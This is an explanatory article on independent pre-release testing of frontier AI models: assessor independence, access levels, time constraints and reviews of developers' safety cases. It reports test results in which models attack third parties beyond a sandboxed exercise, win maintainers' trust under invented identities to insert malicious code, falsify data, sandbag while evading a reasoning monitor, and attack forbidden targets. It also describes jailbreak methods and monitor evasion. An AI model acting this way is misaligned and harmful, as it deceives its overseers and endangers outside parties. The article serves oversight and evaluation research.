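# Third-party assessment of frontier AI before release: independence of the assessors and depth of the assessment

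## What is third-party assessment of frontier AI before release?

In a third-party assessment of frontier AI, an organisation separate from the developer examines the developer's most capable models, or how it builds and guards them. Before a release, the assessors usually get temporary access to the model, test it for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, and give their findings to the developer, which then decides whether and how to release it. Some assessors run few or no tests and instead read the developer's own evidence and judge whether it is enough to support the developer's conclusion.

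Third-party assessment of frontier AI before release is a recent practice. Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The practice drew little attention outside the field until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other admissions of misbehaving models followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In late September, executives of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

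Developers also test their own models, generally with more staff, computing power and inside knowledge than any outsider has. But they gain from an early release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Publishing all the evidence would be a poor solution, because some of it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for showing such material to outsiders, who then report their conclusions to the public.

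### From training to release

A model changes throughout its training, so an assessor needs a fixed version to work on. This is called a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and later the final launch candidates. Further training can change what a model does, so a result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the version that the public gets.

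The tests depend largely on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A framework sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the developer commits to act. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity for a model that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across well-protected systems without human guidance. In September 2026, the trade outlet Forkast reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it. The finding appeared in Astra's system card, the report on a model's properties and risks that a developer typically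 publishes at release.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, describes the usual sequence. The developer first measures whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds mitigations, such as filters or training to refuse certain requests, measures how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can join at either stage. In the first stage, a biologist might check whether a test of laboratory knowledge captures the step that holds back weapon-makers. In the second, a team might try to bypass the finished safeguards.

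Until recently, external evaluators often tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Some assessors think release is the wrong deadline, because a company can use a model internally long before the public sees it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

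### Evaluation, review, verification and audit

The terms for this work overlap, and companies and journalists use them loosely. Under the White House pledge, a company may choose an auditor or an evaluator, although the two do different jobs. "Assessment" is the broadest term. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it only for a broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim, and uses "evaluation" for a particular test within that assessment. The table applies the main terms to a developer's hypothetical claim that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon.

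| Term | What the assessor does | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures a property of the model, or of the company that runs it | Sets the model virology problems and scores the answers |
| Review | Reads the developer's methods, results and reasoning | Asks whether the developer's own biology tests bear the claim out |
| Verification | Confirms one specific statement | Re-runs a test to see whether the reported score holds |
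| Audit | Checks claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence directly | Compares test records, safeguards and release decisions with the safety framework |

A review can sometimes be an adequate substitute for testing. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it internally and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

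Verification is rarer, partly because developers' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. A good test result does not certify that a system is safe, either. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for an outside evaluation to give confident assurance of safety.

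Assessments are also labelled by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself. A second party has a direct interest in the product, like a business that tries out a model before buying it. A third party is separate from the developer and has no such interest as a user. The line between first-party and third-party assessment is not always sharp. For example, the Frontier Model Forum counts hiring outside specialists to design tests for a developer's internal use as third-party assessment, though this is close to a first-party assessment with outside help.

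Assessors also differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the learned parameters) and the intermediate values it computes as it runs. None of these necessarily includes training data, internal documents or conversations with staff, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a separate kind of access. They found that most assessors have only black-box access.

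### Who the assessors are

Non-profits do much of the specialised work. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Brundage and colleagues classify Apollo as a non-profit, though its website also promotes a tool called Watcher. SecureBio tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance with its Virology Capabilities Test. ITPro reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) for gaps.

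Government institutes cover several dangers. The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous action, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. As a state body, it can draw on national-security expertise that few private groups can match. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, mostly national governments. The network's guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, deals with tests that software can grade automatically.

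Commercial firms tend to bring methods and experience from work for other clients. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will attack models to expose weaknesses (red-teaming), test safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Another firm, Irregular, tests models' hacking ability. Vals AI compares models on benchmarks, many drawn from professional work such as law and finance.

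Few people do this work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI. The group includes people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the field from inside and also have a stake in its growth.

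### The steps of an ordinary engagement

Most assessors have worked from outside the company, through an interface to the model (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Since September 2026, a few have begun embedded assessment, working inside the developer much as employees do. The usual outside arrangement is easiest to follow at OpenAI, which has published extracts from its contracts. Other developers' terms are mostly secret and may differ.

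Third-party assessment begins with a contract in which the assessor agrees to non-disclosure and settles with the developer what it will test. OpenAI offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result, though some decline. The contract extracts define confidential information broadly, including the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor may use its work for research but needs written approval to publish any of it. One extract exempts findings in non-commercial research that come from the publicly released version, so the limits are tightest on what an assessor learns before release.

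Access to a checkpoint comes next. For GPT-5, some assessors in biology and cybersecurity received versions both with and without safety mitigations. The unmitigated versions matter because testers who see only refusals cannot tell whether the model has the knowledge to answer. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues list practical problems with access: strict query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who update the model partway through, which invalidates earlier results.

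Then the assessor runs its tests, and the time available limits what it can try. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing in 2024. The first is automated tests, which can quickly spot possible problems and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If these find something worrying, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks. The most intensive tier can take several weeks and may include trials of whether people perform a task better with the model's help. A tester with ten days' notice will struggle to get beyond the second tier.

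The assessor then shares a draft with the developer. OpenAI says that it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but its right of approval also lets it decide what is published. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published their own reports after such a check. In other cases the public gets only a paragraph in the system card, sometimes with little detail about the method. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. The developer keeps control of the release decision throughout.

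### Depth and independence

A finding deserves more weight when the assessment was deeper and the assessor more independent. Depth depends on what the assessor could see, how long it had, and how much it checked for itself instead of taking the developer's word. Independence depends on who chose the assessor, who pays it, what other business it has with the developer, and whether it can publish an unwelcome result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats access and structural independence as separate problems, and two cases that NPR describes show why.

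SecureBio, a non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access at Anthropic, so they stand to see far more than SecureBio did. But the two companies' relationship also includes promoting businesses' use of Anthropic's tools, which gives Accenture an obvious commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses.

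Developers can also adjust independence and depth separately. Anthropic is developing three tiers for its outside evaluators, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Lowest-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Top-tier evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee, but their publication rights are much the same as the middle tier's.

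## What can outside testers establish before a model is released?

Outside testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test server even once, it has that ability. If it fails, the cause may be a real limit, a refusal, a poor prompt, a faulty tool or too few attempts. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test results, including those of outside partners, as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers spend much of their effort ruling out the other explanations for a failure, which requires access to the right versions of the model and enough time to use them.

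### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into three functions. In confirmation, assessors check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In robustness work, they examine the same safety claims using methods they choose. In supplementation, they contribute expertise or labor to the developer's internal testing. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, while a model near one might need robustness work as well. The depth of outside assessment would then depend heavily on the developer's own estimate of how near the threshold is.

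Assessors confirm a developer's results mostly by reading its documents, but they can also replicate a test by running it again. Replication requires nearly the same model version and the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules, some of which developers may not want to share. Assessors usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. A second run can expose programming errors, biased scoring, or a score that changes when the prompt is slightly reworded, but it cannot show that the test measured the right thing.

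The way testers score refusals can change whether a model's result crosses a threshold. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct, which it treats as a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio excludes refused questions and got 57.8%. All three scores are far above the 31% that OpenAI takes as the score of a strong human expert, so the scoring method did not affect the conclusion. It did affect the conclusion on another OpenAI test, which covers laboratory know-how that rarely appears in print. Astra scored 63.3% on its actual answers, below the 80% threshold, but 90% with refusals counted as correct.

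In an open-ended assessment, one of two forms of robustness work, outsiders start from their own idea of what could go wrong. For example, METR has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research without help, and Apollo Research builds situations in which a model might have a reason to deceive. The assessors need a model close to the one the public will get, and staff who know both the subject and elicitation, the skill of drawing out a model's full ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people with both kinds of knowledge are scarce and outside methods vary in quality. A clean result from one group is therefore modest evidence, but it becomes much stronger if several groups get the same result with different methods.

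In adversarial testing, assessors act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They may gradually overcome a model's refusals over a long conversation, or write the name of a chemical in a notation that its filters do not recognise. They need the safeguards switched on, a list of known weaknesses to avoid repeating old work, and a clear statement of what the developer means to block. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a gap, which the developer can then work to repair. If the assessors find no gap, this suggests only that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail.

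Before OpenAI launched Astra, four private red-teaming firms attacked the model's safeguards through a special interface that showed them at which stage the system had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. But OpenAI's own automated search, with far more computing power and with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them before launch and says it expects jailbreaks to remain a problem for all AI models.

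OpenAI also had outside help in testing Astra from Velocity Bio, a company that generates data for drug discovery, which supplied laboratory measurements of 411 variants of a human protein. The measurements were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. OpenAI gave the model roughly half of them and asked it to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the warning threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after surveying 14 outside experts. Help like this can make a developer's test much better, but it does not give the public an independent finding, because OpenAI ran the test, chose the threshold and interpreted the score.

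### What each kind of access adds

Testers who see only a model's outputs can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that such testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger).

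Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with the right prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, a tester who makes a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If nothing happens in *n* independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate in that setting is below about 3/*n*; that bound is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.015% after 20,000. A developer that limits the number of queries therefore limits how reassuring a clean result can be.

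Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do, so many testers ask for a "helpful-only" version, without the trained tendency to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an example from OpenAI's previous flagship model. SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for launch refused. The helpful-only version set a new high score and reliably found a known method that defeated a commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out.

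The public does not get the helpful-only version, so testers can learn little from it about how the finished product behaves with its safeguards in place. SecureBio asks for both a version as close as possible to the released one and one without filters or safety training.

A model's written reasoning helps a tester work out whether it failed a task because it refused, misunderstood, or deliberately did badly. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. It never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 noticed they were being tested. Reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence because models are getting better at controlling what they write in it. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning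 of around 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one case, Astra described a sunlit desk throughout its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

Grey-box access lets testers measure a model's behavior more precisely. If they can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, they can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear, so they need fewer runs. Some grey-box arrangements also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. Fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training has suppressed, which gives testers a better idea of the worst case.

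With white-box access, testers can also search for attacks by following the model's internal calculations, and can train simple detectors for patterns associated with, say, lying. In models whose weights anyone can download, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. But in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model. The methods could plausibly help test a frontier model before release, but the evidence comes from other models.

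Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deeper access. An outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from its output probabilities, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers could handle most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and offering deeper access through a controlled interface. Arranging such access takes staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

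### Access levels

According to Charnock and colleagues, better access reduces two kinds of error. Testers can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). Helpful-only versions of the model, fine-tuning and access to internals reduce false negatives, because each gives testers another way to reach an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. False positives are reduced mainly by time and background information, which let testers repeat a surprising result and look for other explanations.

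A model may score well on a test because it has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on a browser component, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. To guard against the same problem, SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest.

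Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which describe what a tester receives. They are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, broad outline of training data, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
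| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | AL1 plus a detailed account of the developer's test methods and the model's tools and settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full internals and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

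The three levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code leaves the matter open and this is the researchers' own reading. The paper is slightly inconsistent about AL1, giving testers at least 20 business days in its table but describing the time in its text as minimal and too short for designing new tests. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies today.

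A developer cannot always make up for giving testers too little of one thing by giving them more of another. Access to output probabilities can save some time because testers need fewer runs, but many internal documents are of little use to someone with only a week to read them. A backdoor is also hard to find from outputs alone, however much documentation the tester has.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

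The UK AI Security Institute built a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects, and OpenAI summarises the results in the system card. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could do no real harm. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked third parties. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win its maintainers' trust and get them to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked third parties in 2 of 500 runs.

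The institute also studied whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that takes a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be inflated if its training data included similar problems. A model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. Limited time kept the institute from completing its monitoring tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

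Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own specialists got a more worrying result. They let Astra run with up to 64 subordinate agents and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the targets and conditions differed. But anyone who had seen only Irregular's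 results would probably have underestimated Astra, which OpenAI later rated as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with written questions, practical computer tasks and conversations led by its own biologists. The model beat every human expert on all four sets of questions. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from their scientific papers, and its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters for these tests. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, and only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. Astra later refused 82.9% on the same test, but also refused more harmless requests. OpenAI had improved its safety training in the meantime, though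 it is unclear whether SecureBio's result contributed to this.

The effect of these tests on release dates is harder to see. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to secure its systems, according to its own account. It then delayed development and launch while it strengthened its safeguards, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Model Meets Its ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Threshold*. OpenAI cited the breach and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. Irregular's tests and OpenAI's own both contributed to the assessment of that ability. The UK institute's findings did not stop the launch on 3 September, and some of its follow-up experiments were still running. OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra because the model respected restrictions more often than its predecessor, and it added monitoring for customers similar to the system it uses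 internally.

Outside testing has a more visible effect when it finds a specific fault. The American institute CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, by combining ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. A fault like that is much easier to act on than a finding that a model has become harder to monitor, which may have no quick fix.

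### Four business days with Astra

NPR reports that SecureBio had access to Astra for four business days, or six calendar days including the weekend, which was one business day fewer than agreed. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary, which is five times what SecureBio got and four times what was agreed. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. It had slightly longer with GPT-5.5, a less capable model, which it could access from 2 to 9 April 2026.

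SecureBio's four days of testing were useful. It had an ordinary pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, which gave it much of the access to the model itself that AL1 calls for. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had ever seen on its virology questions. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening, the helpful-only version scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. But one of Astra's answers was the first to receive full marks both for its strategy and for getting past the screening.

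An answer like that calls for a longer assessment. SecureBio's experts doubted the method's efficiency and reliability, and its practical feasibility remained uncertain. More time might have settled whether this was a serious new ability or a clever answer that would fail in a laboratory, although some such questions would need experiments that no pre-release test is likely to include.

Other outside testers have had similarly little time. Palisade's Dave Kasten, who described 10 to 14 days' notice as common, told NPR that he expects the shortage of time to get worse. Apollo had three days with Astra, compared with SecureBio's four. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

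By one account, testers with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a test that went wrong. The resulting errors are mostly false negatives, since the first attempt at a hard task often understates what a model can do. False positives can also occur when nobody has time to check a surprising success.

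Developers can reasonably object that a long test can delay a release and take up staff who would otherwise be working on the model. The model may also change during 20 business days of testing. Testers can start with an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version, but this requires the developer to involve them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

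### When the test differs from real use

Even with more time, testers would still have some doubt, because a model may behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

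Two tests of Astra show how much results depend on the setting. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But in the UK institute's test, which also involved frustrating hacking problems and a tempting way out, Astra attacked third parties in 12% of runs. OpenAI later expanded its system card to stress that passing these tests does not establish that Astra will respect restrictions elsewhere. The comparison is also a good argument for outside testing, since the institute used a different design and found a problem that OpenAI had missed.

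Tests of dangerous knowledge have a similar gap. Even if a model outscores virologists on written questions, a beginner using it might still be unable to grow a virus. Testers use the questions as a proxy because testing that practical ability directly would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo found signs of it in the reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that, because of the high evaluation awareness and limited time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

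A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, which hides a problem, or misbehave because it thinks nothing is real, which exaggerates one. The UK institute faced the second possibility, since Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. The 12% figure is much less alarming if Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake. However, a model might attack real outsiders if it mistook them for fake ones, and models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted out of bounds in real incidents.

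Tests of ability are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would sandbag on its own, but testers can no longer count on detecting sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning.

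Developers and testers have some ways to reduce these problems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra taking over at the final step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Replaying real tasks gives better evidence than an artificial puzzle, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method also depends on internal records that outside testers do not normally have.

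The main argument for continuing to test is that the alternatives are worse. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen doubts how far results carry over, but thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Both men work in the field, so they are not neutral, but the record from Astra partly supports their views. Irregular's working exploits are real whether or not the model knew it was being tested. Clean results need more caution, especially when they come from a few days' work with a model that often suspected a test.

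## What does a review of the developer's own safety evidence show?

Developers hold records that outsiders could not reproduce in a few days of testing, such as records of how they trained each model and how their own staff use it. In a sufficiency review, outsiders draw on some of this material to judge whether the developer's evidence and argument support its conclusion.

The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, but in the last one it found that Anthropic's own evidence was too weak to establish that conclusion. METR published all three after the models were in public use, so none was a pre-deployment assessment.

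### The steps of a sufficiency review

Reviewers begin by listing the developer's claims and working out how they fit together. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Anthropic also considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and argued that each added little risk.

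The reviewers then trace each claim to its evidence. Besides the public material, METR received the full text of the risk report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to judge that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. Some evidence had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR pointed out that a model can be easy to trick and still very capable.

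A safety argument also depends on unwritten assumptions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on, such as that the company had not trained the model to conceal an ability or to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

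Reviewers ask questions where the documents leave a gap. METR asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute between models (the computing power needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms)
- how far training might have made the model's reasoning less candid
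- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it

The question about training was the most productive. Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. Such pressure matters to the argument because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. Their absence from its reasoning is then weaker evidence of good behaviour.

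Next, the reviewers judge whether the conclusion follows. METR rated each claim on whether there was enough information, how rigorous the analysis was and how far METR agreed. It found no "critical" problems, which would be likely to affect the main conclusion, but three "significant" ones, which made a claim meaningfully less certain. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that simple reasoning about bad goals might never appear in writing. For similar reasons, METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the alignment tests. Anthropic had also not explained how complex an action would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

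METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. The last step of a review is to identify what would change the judgement, and METR's reasoning suggests that greater abilities could. METR said future models able to do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours would need harder and more realistic tests. It also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so readers would know which results could overturn the conclusion.

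Anthropic changed a good deal in response. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. But METR only began its official review on 20 August 2025 and dated it 28 October, months after Anthropic released Opus 4 in May, which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covered at the time.

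### Methodology reviews

In a methodology review, outsiders check whether a developer's tests measure what they are supposed to measure. The Frontier Model Forum lists this separately from a sufficiency review, which it calls a holistic review. A methodology reviewer can find a test sound without judging whether the model is safe.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss before the model's release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA score might determine whether a model counted as "High" risk under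 OpenAI's framework. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and ran all the models again.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The remaining one was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore tell readers that the tests had improved, but not what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. A sufficiency review would have to treat the undisclosed thresholds as a gap in the argument.

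The gpt-oss review has one clear advantage over METR's reviews of Anthropic, which is that OpenAI received the recommendations before release, while it could still rerun its experiments.

### Claude Opus 4.6

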